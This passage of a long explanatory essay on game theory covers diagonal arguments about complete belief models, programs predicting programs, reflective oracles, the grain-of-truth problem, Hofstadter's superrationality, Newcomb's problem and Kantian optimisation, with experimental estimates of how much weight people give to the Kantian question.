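|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | yes | no | no |
| Row 2 | yes | no | yes |
| Row 3 | no | no | yes |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right is yes, no, yes. Reversing each entry gives no, yes, no. This differs from row 1 at the first place, from row 2 at the second and from row 3 at the third, so it matches no row in the table. The method works for any table with as many places as rows, even an infinite one. For Russell's paradox, let each row and each place stand for a set, with "yes" meaning that the place's set is a member of the row's set. The reversed diagonal then has "yes" for exactly the sets that are not members of themselves, and no row matches it.

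An earlier result of Brandenburger's relies only on counting. If Ann and Bob have three states each, Bob's states form seven non-empty sets, but Ann can assume at most three of them, one in each of her own states. Cantor's theorem extends this to infinite models. The later result is stronger because it applies even where counting doesn't rule out a complete model. An ordinary first-order language can define only as many sets as there are whole numbers, so an infinite model has enough states for a player to assume each one. Some infinite models are complete for a language that can't express what the players consider possible, but the hole becomes unavoidable once the language can describe the reversed diagonal.

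Abramsky and Zvesper (2010), in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, trace the problem to negation. They start from a theorem that William Lawvere published in 1969. Suppose that for every description that sorts a set's members into those that fit and those that don't, some member of the set represents that description. Then every operation on truth values has a fixed point, a value it leaves unchanged. But "not" swaps true and false, so it has no fixed point, and some description must lack a representative. The election in which voters back the apparent loser had no correct forecast for the same reason. They also show that the two-player paradox reduces to Lawvere's argument, and they extend the paradox to longer chains of people with beliefs about one another.

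A language without negation can avoid the paradox. For any finite or countable sets of strategies, Brandenburger and Keisler constructed a model that is complete for one such language, which has "and", "or", "every", "some", "believes" and "assumes". In this language, the players can say that Ann thinks Bob may consider her actual state possible, but not its negation, which is the statement that defines D. Brandenburger and Keisler leave open whether some language can avoid the holes and still express everything game theorists need, such as the players' belief in one another's rationality.

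Completeness is also easy to achieve if players only have to believe each statement rather than assume it. The model can give Ann one state for each of Bob's, in which she is certain that he is in that state and so believes everything true of it. Completeness can also be required of only one player. Ann can have a state for every non-empty set of Bob's states as long as Bob doesn't need one for every non-empty set of hers.

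A hole is a possible belief that the model leaves out, and it need not affect the beliefs a player actually has. A model with a few states for each player has many holes, yet it can specify exactly what Ann and Bob believe and whether their choices are best responses. The theorem matters more to theorists who need a complete model, meaning one without holes. Brandenburger and Keisler note that two analyses of how rational players eliminate bad strategies require complete models, and that both must restrict the players' language to get them.

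### Programs that predict programs

Even if a player can have the right beliefs, they may still be unable to work them out. Rubinstein (1998) points out in *Modeling Bounded Rationality* that the standard picture of a rational person assumes an unlimited ability to calculate without mistakes. The economist Ken Binmore argued that even unlimited computing power would not be enough for perfect prediction.

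In *Modeling Rational Players* (1987), Binmore considered players that are Turing machines, which are idealised computer programs with unlimited time and memory. He concluded that such a machine can't predict its opponent perfectly "and simultaneously participate in the action of the game" (quoted in *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015). This limit applies even if the players exchange their full code before the game, although a perfectly rational machine ought to be able to predict an opponent whose design it knows in full.

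The game of matching pennies shows why players cannot fully model one another. Ann wins if both coins show the same side, and Bob wins if they differ. Ann's program predicts which side Bob's will show and shows the same one, while Bob's predicts which side Ann's will show and shows the other. The two programs can't both predict correctly, because one of them always loses. If each predicts by running the other, neither ever finishes, because Ann's program runs Bob's, which runs Ann's, and so on.

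The general case uses another diagonal argument. Suppose a program called Predictor could read the code of any program that shows heads or tails and always report correctly which side it will show. A programmer could then write Contrarian, which runs Predictor on Contrarian's own code and shows the opposite side. (A theorem of Stephen Kleene's guarantees that a program can refer to its own code.) Whatever Predictor reports about Contrarian is wrong, so every real predictor either makes a mistake about some program or sometimes runs forever without answering.

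Luca Anderlini in 1990 and David Canning in 1992 developed this idea into formal results about games between Turing machines that receive descriptions of their opponents. No such machine can find a best response in every game against every opponent. Canning avoided this problem by restricting the games and opponents a machine faces.

Giving every player more computing power doesn't let them fully model one another. A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that correctly reports whether any ordinary program will eventually stop. A program with a halting oracle can predict ordinary programs, but it can't in general predict other programs that have one.

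The predictor often has to be more powerful than its target. *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, by Nachbar and Zame, discusses players who are finite automata, machines with a fixed amount of memory. Every automaton's strategy has a best response that another automaton can play, but finding that response may require a procedure that no automaton can run. A Turing machine can always find it. Ann can therefore fully model a weaker Bob, but they can't each be stronger than the other.

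Binmore's argument applies only to a predictor that must give a definite answer about every program, including programs that can run the predictor. If Bob's program always stops within 1,000 steps and Ann's can run for a million, Ann's program can run Bob's to the end and match its coin. A predictor that occasionally returns "don't know" also avoids the contradiction, and it might still predict nearly every opponent it faces correctly.

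### Learning and the grain of truth

Players who can't predict one another might learn to do so by playing repeatedly. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved an encouraging theorem about players who repeat the same game forever. Each player starts by assigning probabilities to the strategies the others might follow across all rounds. The players see every move, update their probabilities by Bayes' rule, and always play a best response to their current beliefs. They know their own payoffs but not necessarily anyone else's.

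Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) explain in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that these players eventually behave almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain more than a small amount, ε, by switching strategy. This holds for every ε above zero, though the players may take longer to reach a smaller ε. The theorem requires each player's initial beliefs to contain a "grain of truth", which means they give a positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use.

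This condition is harder to meet than it looks because the players' actual strategies are best responses to their own beliefs. The set of strategies they consider possible must therefore include the best responses to beliefs about that same set.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example in which this works, based on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Ann and Bob repeat their swap every week. They consider only strategies of the form "be honest until week t or until the other cheats, then cheat forever", plus the version that never cheats first. If Ann is sure that Bob will start cheating in week 10, her best response, unless she is very impatient, is to start in week 9, which is also a strategy in the set. Whatever probabilities the players start with, they end up either both honest forever or both cheating forever.

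This arrangement fails if we add tit-for-tat, which starts honestly and then copies the other player's last move. Ann might cheat in week 9 because she expects Bob to cheat in week 10, and then send an object again in case he is playing tit-for-tat and will forgive her, but no strategy in the enlarged set follows this pattern. Including every possible strategy doesn't solve the problem, because there are too many to give each a positive probability.

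Nachbar (1996) identified a conflict between predicting well and choosing well. Suppose Ann and Bob repeatedly play matching pennies, and Ann wins a round when the coins match. She follows a definite rule that determines which side she shows after any history of play. She thinks Bob might use the strategy of working out which side she will show and showing the other. Against this strategy, she loses every round. If she learned to predict it and played a best response, she would start matching Bob's coin, but the strategy makes that impossible. So either she never learns to predict it, or she doesn't play a best response to what she has learned.

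Nachbar's theorem covers repeated games in which neither player has a dominant choice and having to reveal a definite move first is a disadvantage. In these games, no set of strategies can meet four conditions at once. The first is that players learn to predict one another. The second is that the set includes an approximately best response for each player. The third is that the set allows simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping heads and tails. The fourth is that, for every random strategy in the set, there is also a definite one that makes only moves the random strategy would make with more than some minimum probability.

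A rational player has a reason to randomise only if heads and tails look equally good. This limits randomising as a way out, even though a coin-tosser's strategy is the same with heads and tails swapped. Foster and Young showed in 2001 how easily this condition fails. Suppose winning with heads pays Ann $1.01 and winning with tails pays her $1. She is indifferent only if she thinks Bob shows heads with a probability of exactly 1/2.01, or about 0.4975. If her estimate is even slightly different, she should choose one side for certain.

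Foster and Young changed the payoffs by small random amounts drawn from a continuous range. With probability 1, the players' beliefs then never produce an exact tie between choices, so each player has a single best choice in every round. If both could predict these choices, the one who was going to lose would switch. The players therefore don't learn to predict each other, and their play doesn't approach an equilibrium.

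### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues avoid these contradictions with an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A program can ask the oracle whether another program, which may use the same oracle, outputs 1 with probability greater than a given number p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

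This is enough to deal with Contrarian. Suppose Contrarian queries the oracle on whether it is more likely than not to output 1, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. A constant answer is always wrong, because Contrarian outputs 0 whenever the oracle answers yes and 1 whenever it answers no. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, Contrarian outputs 1 half the time, which is exactly the threshold at which the oracle may answer at random. No other probability works. If the oracle answered yes 30 per cent of the time, for example, Contrarian would output 1 with a probability of 0.7, and the oracle would have to answer yes every time.

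A player can use the oracle to choose between two actions without running the other player's program. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the player writes a small program that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, where u₁ and u₀ are the expected payoffs of the first and second actions. This probability is above one half exactly when the first action is better. The player asks the oracle whether the probability is above one half, then takes the first action if the answer is yes and the second otherwise.

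In matching pennies, let a and b be the probabilities that Ann and Bob show heads, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth 0. Heads is worth b to Ann and tails is worth 1 − b, so her program outputs 1 with probability b. Bob's program outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If a were above one half, Bob would show tails for certain, so Ann would too, and a would be 0. If a were below one half, Bob would show heads for certain, so Ann would too, and a would be 1. So a must be one half, and by the same reasoning so must b. The random answers at the threshold serve the same purpose as the vertical line that completed the graph for Holmes and Moriarty.

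Fallenstein and colleagues proved that players who choose in this way play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that leads to it. The players evaluate their actions causally, so both still cheat in the swap. Honesty is always worth a dollar less than cheating, or one third on the scaled range. A program comparing honesty with cheating therefore outputs 1 with probability one third, and the oracle's answer is no.

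Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to build a large set of strategies with a grain of truth. It contains every computable strategy, along with best responses to a wide range of beliefs about the set itself. They also considered players who don't know what game they are in and may never find out, because a rational player can avoid an action that seems dangerous and so never learn that it is safe. Players do better with Thompson sampling, in which they pick a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, act on it for a while, and then pick again. If everyone does this, the probability that each player is using an approximately best response approaches 1.

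No program can compute a reflective oracle's answers, but Leike and colleagues proved that at least one such oracle is limit-computable. That is, a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on each answer, though nobody can tell when a guess is close enough. The construction starts with rough answers to the first few questions, runs the programs involved for a limited number of steps, and discards answers inconsistent with the results. It then adds questions, steps and precision. A reflective oracle can't be used as a halting oracle, because its random answers conceal too much information.

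### What work since 2025 adds

The 2016 paper didn't fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem because it relied on Thompson sampling, while the problem concerned ordinary Bayesian players. Wyeth and colleagues supplied the missing proof by constructing beliefs that give some weight to every strategy in the oracle-based set and showing that the best responses to these beliefs are also in the set. In a known, computable game that repeats forever, players with these beliefs come arbitrarily close to equilibrium play, and all the strategies involved can be limit-computable.

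This doesn't contradict Nachbar, because the set doesn't meet his condition about definite counterparts to random strategies. One strategy in the set, built by a diagonal argument, goes through a list of all programs with access to the oracle, one per round. In round t, it asks the oracle what program t is more likely to do next and does the opposite. Every definite strategy in the set is on the list, so each one differs from this strategy in at least one round.

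Foster and Young's argument fails because the set of games and strategies is countable, so payoffs cannot be changed by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle also shifts the players' beliefs so that heads and tails have exactly equal value. This is a legitimate answer to the theorem, but it relies on the exactness that Foster and Young found implausible.

The assumption that everyone uses the same oracle is harder to defend. Suppose Ann and Bob each choose left or right and win only if they choose the same side. Under one reflective oracle both choose left, and under another both choose right. If they used different oracles, each could be certain of the other's choice and still be wrong. A shared oracle therefore settles in advance which equilibrium the players will reach. Wyeth and colleagues admit that this assumption is hard to justify, but suggest that it might suit members of a common culture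 or parts of a single mind.

Kusum (2026) shows in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* why the random answers are essential. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that weighs a vast class of hypotheses, favouring those with shorter descriptions. A predictor is optimal for a class if the data never favour any hypothesis in the class over the predictor by more than a fixed factor. In the standard version, the optimal predictor's forecasts are not computable, only limit-computable. An oracle that always gives definite answers can be strong enough to compute those forecasts, but it also enlarges the class of hypotheses, and it can't compute the forecasts of an optimal predictor for the larger class. With a reflective oracle, the class contains an optimal predictor whose forecasts are computable using the same oracle.

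Hypotheses can therefore refer to the predictor's own forecasts, which helps with sequences that are only partly predictable. Suppose every second digit in a sequence of zeros and ones repeats the one before it, and the other digits can be anything. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had shown that the ordinary Solomonoff predictor can fail to learn this rule if someone uses its forecasts to choose the free digits, although a rescaled version succeeds. Kusum proved that the reflective predictor learns every computable rule of this kind, however the free digits arise.

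Kusum also proved that the reflective predictor is calibrated on every sequence. If it repeatedly gives a one a probability of around 70 per cent, about 70 per cent of those digits turn out to be ones. In a sequence where each digit is the one to which the predictor gives the lower probability, forecasts that stayed well away from 50 per cent would be badly calibrated, so they have to approach 50 per cent. The predictor still can't predict the next digit, but its probabilities end up matching the long-run frequencies.

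Kusum constructed an optimal predictor whose forecasts contain enough information to compute every hypothesis in its class, and nothing outside it. It is still unknown whether all optimal predictors in the class have this property.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that predict their own actions and everyone else's. It uses reflective oracles to give these agents a grain of truth, so their predictions of one another are consistent at every level of "I predict that you predict". An agent's own action can then be evidence about what similar agents will do. Such agents don't necessarily approach a Nash equilibrium, and two identical ones may both be honest in the swap.

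### Playing well without a complete model

The negative theorems rule out complete and exact mutual prediction. Ann and Bob can't make every assumption that a rich enough language can express about them, and no program can give a correct, definite forecast of every program that can use that forecast. In games like matching pennies, two rational players can't both learn to predict each other's exact moves.

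Playing well often requires much less than a full model of the other player. By the causal standard, Ann needs no model of Bob in the swap, because cheating is dominant. In matching pennies, she can toss a fair coin and win half the time on average, even against an opponent who knows everything about her except how the coin will land. She can do better with partial knowledge. If all she knows about Bob is that he shows heads 55 per cent of the time, she can win 55 per cent of the rounds by always showing heads, at least until he notices. Wyeth and colleagues make a similar point about rock, paper, scissors, where someone whose opponent has usually chosen rock might sensibly choose paper instead of randomising as the equilibrium requires.

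## Choosing as if similar players will choose the same

A player who is very like you is easier to predict. If Ann and Bob think alike and face the same choice, Ann can watch her own reasoning and expect Bob's to reach the same conclusion. According to the symmetry argument, Ann should make whichever choice is best when both make it, because they will choose alike.

### The argument step by step

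The best-known version comes from Douglas Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*. Applied to the swap of objects in boxes, it runs as follows:

1. Both players are in the same position, with the same options and payoffs.
2. Both want as much as possible for themselves and reason correctly, and each knows this about the other.
3. A valid argument convinces everyone who reasons correctly, so if reason tells one player what to do, it tells the other to do the same.
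4. Therefore either both send the object or both send an empty box.
5. Each gets $2 if both are honest and $1 if both cheat.
6. Therefore each should be honest.

Each player is after their own money, and the argument requires neither kindness nor contact between them. Hofstadter compares them to two schoolchildren in different counties who divide 507 by 13. Each can be sure that the other will get 39, because arithmetic is the same everywhere.

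Each player must also rely on the others to reason this way and to rely on the other players in turn. Hofstadter calls such reasoners superrational. The definition refers to itself, because it defines superrational thinkers as those who take into account that they are in a group of superrational thinkers. According to the forum LessWrong, he never published a full theory of superrationality and explained it through examples.

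### A letter to twenty friends

In 1983 Hofstadter tested the idea by writing to 20 friends and asking each to reply with either C, for "cooperate", or D, for "defect", without consulting anyone. Each reply counted as a move against each of the other 19 people. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each person would therefore earn $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. The letter told the friends to maximise their own winnings and described them all as about equally bright.

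Hofstadter hoped that most would cooperate. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so the defectors earned $43 each and the cooperators $15. Any one cooperator would have earned $39 by defecting.

Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the letter. He wanted to cooperate but couldn't justify it, because his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's. Scott Buresh came closest to the symmetry argument. He assumed that everyone was going through the same thoughts, and since he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, he predicted six or seven cooperators. Then he defected, because defecting pays more however many others cooperate.

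The cooperators Hofstadter quotes had other reasons. Daniel Dennett would rather be cheated than cheat someone else, Charles Brenner didn't want to go on record as a defector, and Chris Morgan tossed a coin.

This is evidence against relying on step 4 with real people. The players were clever friends who had the same letter, and even a married couple, Dorothy and Peter Denning, gave different answers. It doesn't refute the argument as advice to ideal reasoners, and Hofstadter later wished the letter had stressed how rational the players were.

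### Newcomb's problem

Nagel's objection is the causal one, and philosophers usually discuss it through Newcomb's problem. A closed box contains either $1 million or nothing, and an open box contains $1,000. You can take only the closed box or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the closed box if it predicted you would take only that box, or left it empty if it predicted you would take both.

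If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, evidential expected value favours taking one box, which is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, over taking both, which is worth $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. Causal expected value favours taking both, because the open box adds $1,000 whether or not the million is already in the other box.

In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) argued that the two puzzles are the same. In his version of the dilemma, each prisoner can take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives $1 million if the other leaves theirs. As in Newcomb's problem, each can take a small sum and may also get a large one, which their own choice can't affect. The only apparent difference is that the large sum depends on the other prisoner's choice, whereas in Newcomb's problem it depends on a prediction.

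Lewis removes this difference in stages. The prediction doesn't have to come before the choice, provided that the choice has no effect on it. Nobody has to predict anything, as long as the million depends on some process that could serve as a basis for prediction. Simulating you would be such a process, and so would putting a replica of you in the same situation and watching what it does. The replica can be imperfect, so the other prisoner, who is in the same position as you, counts as one.

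The swap has exactly this structure. You can keep an object worth $1 to you, and you receive one worth $2 if the other person doesn't keep theirs. Hofstadter's game fits less well because the gain from defecting isn't fixed: it is $2 against a cooperator but only $1 against a defector. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, argues that only some prisoner's dilemmas are Newcomb problems side by side, and that only some Newcomb problems are prisoner's dilemmas. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, discusses another objection, that Lewis overlooks differences in what the participants know.

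### How reliable the other player has to be

Whether or not the two puzzles are identical, Lewis's comparison shows how alike two players must be for evidential reasoning to favour honesty. For the psychological twins, the chance of a match had to be above three quarters, but that calculation assumed the chance was the same whether a player was honest or cheated. More generally, let a be the probability that the other person is honest given that you are, and b the probability that they cheat given that you do. The expected value of honesty is 2a dollars, and that of cheating is b + 3(1 − b), or 3 − 2b. Honesty is worth more when a + b is above 1.5, so the average of a and b must be above 0.75.

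If the other person is 95 per cent likely to match your honesty but only 60 per cent likely to match your cheating, the average chance of a match is 77.5 per cent. Honesty is then worth $1.90 and cheating $1.80.

Lewis's general threshold is (1 + r)/2, where r is the small sum divided by the large one. In the swap, r is 1/2, so the threshold is 0.75. With $1,000 and $1 million, r is 0.001 and the threshold is 0.5005, so a replica that predicts the player's choice barely better than chance is enough. The players can be less alike when there is more to gain from the other's cooperation.

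Lewis would cheat even if he were certain that the other player would match him. He thinks evidential and causal reasoning begin to disagree at the threshold, and he follows causal reasoning in both puzzles.

### Circularity and the two coins

Gaifman also defects in the dilemma, but for a different reason. He objects that step 4 depends essentially on the player's own choosing. Ann's only reason to expect that Bob will be honest if she is honest is that the reasoning that leads her to choose honesty would lead him to choose it too. The acyclicity principle excludes such reasons. Gaifman adds that the argument undermines its own conclusion, because if it proves that Bob will be honest, Ann can get $3 by cheating and so should cheat. He also doubts step 3's assumption that rationality always dictates a single answer.

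Hofstadter replies to the second point that if Ann takes the extra step and decides to cheat, so does Bob, and the $3 disappears. He illustrates this with a story about two concerts on the same night. You want to hear A but are curious about B, and you wish that your friend Jane, who shares your taste exactly, would go to B and report back. The more her taste resembles yours, the more useful her report would be and the less likely she is to go. Hofstadter accepts that the reasoning is circular but calls the circle benign.

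That argument removes the hope of getting $3, but it relies on the kind of reason that Gaifman rules out. Anyone who lets agents use predictions of their own choices, as Skyrms and Joyce do, can accept the circularity.

Gaifman would accept an argument based on independent evidence that the players' actions tend to match, but he denies that their similarity is such evidence. If two people toss identical coins in separate rooms, the long-run frequencies of heads will be close, but one coin landing heads is no sign that the other has. The average of a and b is 0.5 when the two actions are independent, and their correlation is twice the average minus 1. Lewis's threshold of 0.5005 therefore requires a correlation of 0.001, while the swap requires 0.5. Gaifman thinks that even the correlation of 0.001 would take very strong evidence to establish.

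The replies to Hofstadter's letter show the difference. Two friends picked at random would have given the same reply 56 per cent of the time, but only because most of the friends defected. Each cooperator faced 5 cooperators among the other 19 people (26 per cent), while each defector faced 6 (32 per cent). A friend who knew that six people would cooperate therefore couldn't take being one of them as a sign that the others were more likely to cooperate.

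Gaifman's coins are a fair comparison only if people already know how the coins are biased. Suppose two coins have the same unknown bias, and every bias is equally likely. If one lands heads, the probability that the other will too rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the coins are equally likely to be both two-headed or both two-tailed, they are certain to match. So when you don't know what people like you tend to do, your own choice can be evidence of what they will choose. Buresh used his own inclinations as a sample in this way. But 2/3 is below the 0.75 that the swap requires, and your choice stops being informative once you learn the group's tendency by other means.

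Unlike Lewis, Gaifman would take only one box in Newcomb's problem, at least after seeing a long series of trials in which people who took one box got rich. He compares refusing to learn from such a record to betting on heads at even odds after a coin has landed tails 90 times in 100. A similar record in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with results hidden until the end so that players couldn't respond to one another, might convince some people to cooperate there too. His verdicts on the two problems are consistent because he thinks evidence has established the correlation in Newcomb's problem but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

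In *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, Schmidt-Petri (2005) also recommends taking one box when the game is repeated indefinitely and both boxes when it is played once. This recommendation relies on the theory of repeated games, in which cooperating now can bring benefits later, so it doesn't support the symmetry argument for a single swap.

### What players can do and what they will do

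Ken Binmore argues that people who make the symmetry argument confuse what players can choose with what they will choose. Each player in the swap can send either box, so all four outcomes are possible. Rational players may end up choosing alike, but that is a conclusion about what they will do, and they could still choose differently. And if cheating is the rational choice, two rational players will both cheat, so the outcome in which both are honest won't happen either.

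In a 2001 conference paper, Schmidt-Petri observes that if the players simply maximise their payoffs, the symmetry of the dilemma already implies that they will behave alike. On the causal view, both will cheat. A defender of cheating can therefore accept step 4 and still reject step 6.

Hofstadter's comparison with arithmetic doesn't support his argument. He says that superrational players don't really choose, any more than children choose what 507 divided by 13 is. But children don't decide on 39 because it would be good if they all wrote 39, and step 5 uses something like that reasoning when it compares $2 with $1. If reason already determines the answer, that comparison can't show what the answer is, and if it doesn't, the players have no guarantee that they will agree.

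Binmore's charge is much weaker against exact doubles. Leslie (1991) imagines having a double in another half of the universe who can't fail to do whatever he does. He can get a bird killed over there by throwing a stone in the right way over here. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing", which he says isn't real causation but is just as good for making sure that things get done. Two such doubles could not produce an unmatched outcome in the swap, whatever they believed about rationality, although people who merely resemble each other could.

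### Kantian optimisation

Economists have developed versions of the symmetry argument that don't depend on predicting what other players will do. They usually call these versions Kantian, after Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. Roemer (2018) contrasts a Nash player, who chooses the best strategy given what the others are doing, with a Kantian player, who chooses the single strategy they would most like everyone to play, which in the swap is honesty.

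Roemer bases this on solidarity, which he defines as people's recognition that they are in the same boat, and distinguishes it from altruism. He rejects the usual explanation that people cooperate because others would otherwise punish them later. In a game with a known last round, that threat unravels, as it did for the chain store. Roemer calls the attempt to fit cooperation into Nash equilibrium "Ptolemaic", after the ancient astronomy that kept the Earth at the centre by adding more and more complications.

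When players choose amounts, a Kantian player can consider scaling everyone's amount up or down by the same factor. A set of amounts is a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium if no player would want any such change. In the example of Cournot's two springs, the price is 12 minus the combined output. In the Nash equilibrium, each owner sells 4 units at a price of 4 and earns 16. If each sells 3 units instead, the price is 6 and each earns 18. This is a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium because neither owner would want to scale both outputs up or down.

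That is better for the owners but worse for their customers, who pay 50% more. Asking the Kantian question protects only the people included in "everyone". It doesn't guarantee a fair division between the owners either. Any split of 6 units passes the test, including 5 and 1, even though the owner who sells one unit earns only 6.

### Giving the question a weight

The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull allow for people who are partly Kantian. In their model, a player's utility is (1 − k) times the payoff they expect, plus k times the payoff they would get if the other player used the same strategy. A player with k = 0 is purely self-interested and one with k = 1 is fully Kantian.

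Suppose you think that the other person in the swap is honest with probability p. With weight k, the two choices are worth:

- honesty: (1 − k) × 2p + k × 2
- cheating: (1 − k) × (1 + 2p) + k × 1

The difference between them is 2k − 1, so honesty wins once k exceeds 1/2, whatever p is.

This is Lewis's threshold in another form. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) interprets k as the probability that each of the others switches to your strategy. If the other person copies you with probability k and otherwise acts independently, the average of a and b is k + (1 − k)/2, which equals 0.75 when k is 1/2. Under the same assumption, the correlation between the two choices is k.

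The same number means different things in the two theories. For an evidential reasoner, it describes how the other player is likely to act, and it can be wrong. Van Leeuwen and Alger, who have measured k in the laboratory, stress that it is part of what Alger and Weibull's players want. Such players can be honest even when they know that nobody will copy them. Lewis could agree that honesty is rational for someone with a k of 0.6, because that person's utilities differ from the dollar amounts. Gaifman also allows Kantian values in the payoffs and sees nothing irrational in them. But this does not help Hofstadter, whose players want only the money.

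### How much weight people give it

Van Leeuwen and Alger (2023), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, tested 136 people at Tilburg University. Each made decisions in 18 two-player games: six sequential prisoner's dilemmas, six trust games and six ultimatum games. Participants were equally likely to be the first or the second player, and said in advance what they would do in each role. They also estimated what other people would do, and earned more for accurate estimates.

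The estimates matter because someone might cooperate out of Kantian concern, dislike of inequality or optimism. One of the trust games shows how the researchers separated these explanations. The first player can stop the game, leaving both players with 30 points, or invest. If the first player invests, the second can keep most of the gains, leaving the first with 10 points and the second with 90, or give some back so that both get the same amount, either 50 or 70 depending on the game. A first player who expects the second to keep most of the gains, and who cares only about what the two of them will actually get, should ignore the difference between 50 and 70. A first player with a Kantian concern, who would give some back in the second role, has more reason to invest when the amount is 70.

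For a single average player, the estimated weight on the Kantian question was 0.10, with a standard error of 0.01. Individual estimates for 112 participants had a median of 0.10 and ranged from −0.16 to 0.72. The researchers left the other 24 out of the main analysis because at least one of their estimated parameters was implausibly large. In a model with risk-averse players, the average weight rises to 0.20.

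A typical weight is therefore well below the 1/2 that the swap requires. The average participant also disliked inequality, which favours honesty because being honest means giving up an advantage over the other person. With the estimated values for all three concerns, and dollars in place of points, honesty in the swap would be worth 2.00 and cheating 2.08 to someone certain that the other person would be honest. The average participant would therefore narrowly prefer to cheat, and would have a stronger reason to cheat if they doubted the other person's honesty.

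These calculations depend heavily on the model, as the effect of risk aversion shows. The evidence that people have some Kantian concern is stronger than the evidence for its exact size. Including this concern made the model fit noticeably better, and every group of participants the researchers identified placed a positive weight on it. The concern may also depend on the setting. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *Does a veil of ignorance trigger the inner Kantian in us?*, designed an experiment to test whether people become more Kantian when reminded that they could have been in the other role. Participants decide whether to sell a "lemon", or dud, to a willing buyer.

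### When the best common choice is a gamble

Unlike the swap, Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma has no plain choice that is good if everyone makes it. A trillionaire writes to 20 leading thinkers, who can't contact one another, and offers a billion dollars to anyone who replies within 48 hours, provided nobody else does. If all 20 reason alike, they get nothing whether they all reply or all stay silent, just as any shared deterministic rule fails in the minority game.

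Superrational players would therefore all choose the same probability of replying. If each replies with probability 1/20, the chance that exactly one does so is 20 × 1/20 × (19/20)¹⁹, or about 38 per cent, which is the highest chance any shared probability can give. Each player's own chance of winning is just under 2 per cent.

But suppose you roll the die and the result is not to reply. You will certainly get nothing if you comply, so why not reply anyway? Hofstadter answers that people who would ignore a bad roll never really decided to roll. He suggests imagining a button that rolls the die and then irrevocably sends or withholds your name. The button would let players bind themselves to the roll, but that doesn't explain why a player should press it instead of replying. If the other 19 are rolling dice, a player who replies for certain has a 38 per cent chance of winning, 20 times the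 chance of a player who also rolls, so the superrational solution is not a Nash equilibrium.

The language models in Ilami and Heydari's bar game faced a milder version of this problem. If all ten agents go to the bar with the same probability, their total payoff is highest when that probability is about 0.43. They would then score about 534 on the measure used earlier, compared with 192 for the actual models. But if nine agents go with that probability, the tenth would earn about 8.4 points a round by always going and 1 by staying home.

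Hofstadter tested people's restraint with a lottery in *Scientific American*. The prize was $1 million divided by the total number of entries, and readers could claim as many entries as they liked by writing a number on a postcard. He guessed that 10,000 people would consider it seriously. If they all followed the same strategy, the best one was for each to send a single entry with a probability of about 1 in 6,667, which would have made the average prize nearly $520,000. More than 2,000 people replied, and 1,133 of them asked for one entry. But nine wrote a googol (1 followed by 100 zeros) and fourteen wrote a googolplex (1 followed by a googol of zeros), which reduced the prize to effectively zero. Many who asked for one entry congratulated themselves on cooperating, but their entries alone would have reduced the prize to less than $900.

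### When the players are not quite alike

Even players who all want to follow the symmetry argument may not know what counts as doing the same thing. Grillo (2026), in *Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas*, describes two people with incomes of 1 and 3 who can contribute to a public good. Each person's payoff is the total contribution multiplied by the income that person keeps. In the Nash equilibrium, the poorer person gives nothing and the richer one gives 1.5, for payoffs of 1.5 and 2.25.

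If giving the same share of income counts as the same action, both people want everyone to give half, and the payoffs are 1 and 3. This outcome is efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing, but the poorer person would have done better if neither had cooperated. Roemer's multiplicative equilibrium gives the same result.

Grillo proposes that actions are alike when they give everyone an equal gain over the Nash equilibrium. In the example, the poorer person would give about 0.19 and the richer one about 1.81, and each would gain 0.125. This definition guarantees that cooperation benefits everyone. But, as Grillo acknowledges, it requires comparing one person's utility with another's, which many economists think has no clear meaning.

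*Moral Geometry* (2026) points out that Kantian equilibria depend on the scale on which players measure their actions, because an equal percentage change on one scale can be an unequal change on another. It considers a Kantian player who publicly adopts a scale before meeting a Nash player. If each player wants to do more when the other does more, the Kantian can choose a scale that gives them a higher payoff than in the Nash equilibrium.

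Players in identical positions may still reason differently, or fear that they do. In a game invented by the mathematician Bob Wolf, 20 people each sit in a separate cubicle with a button. Anyone who pushes their button gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person does, those who refrained get nothing. Hofstadter thought it obvious that he should refrain, while Wolf said that he would push without a qualm.

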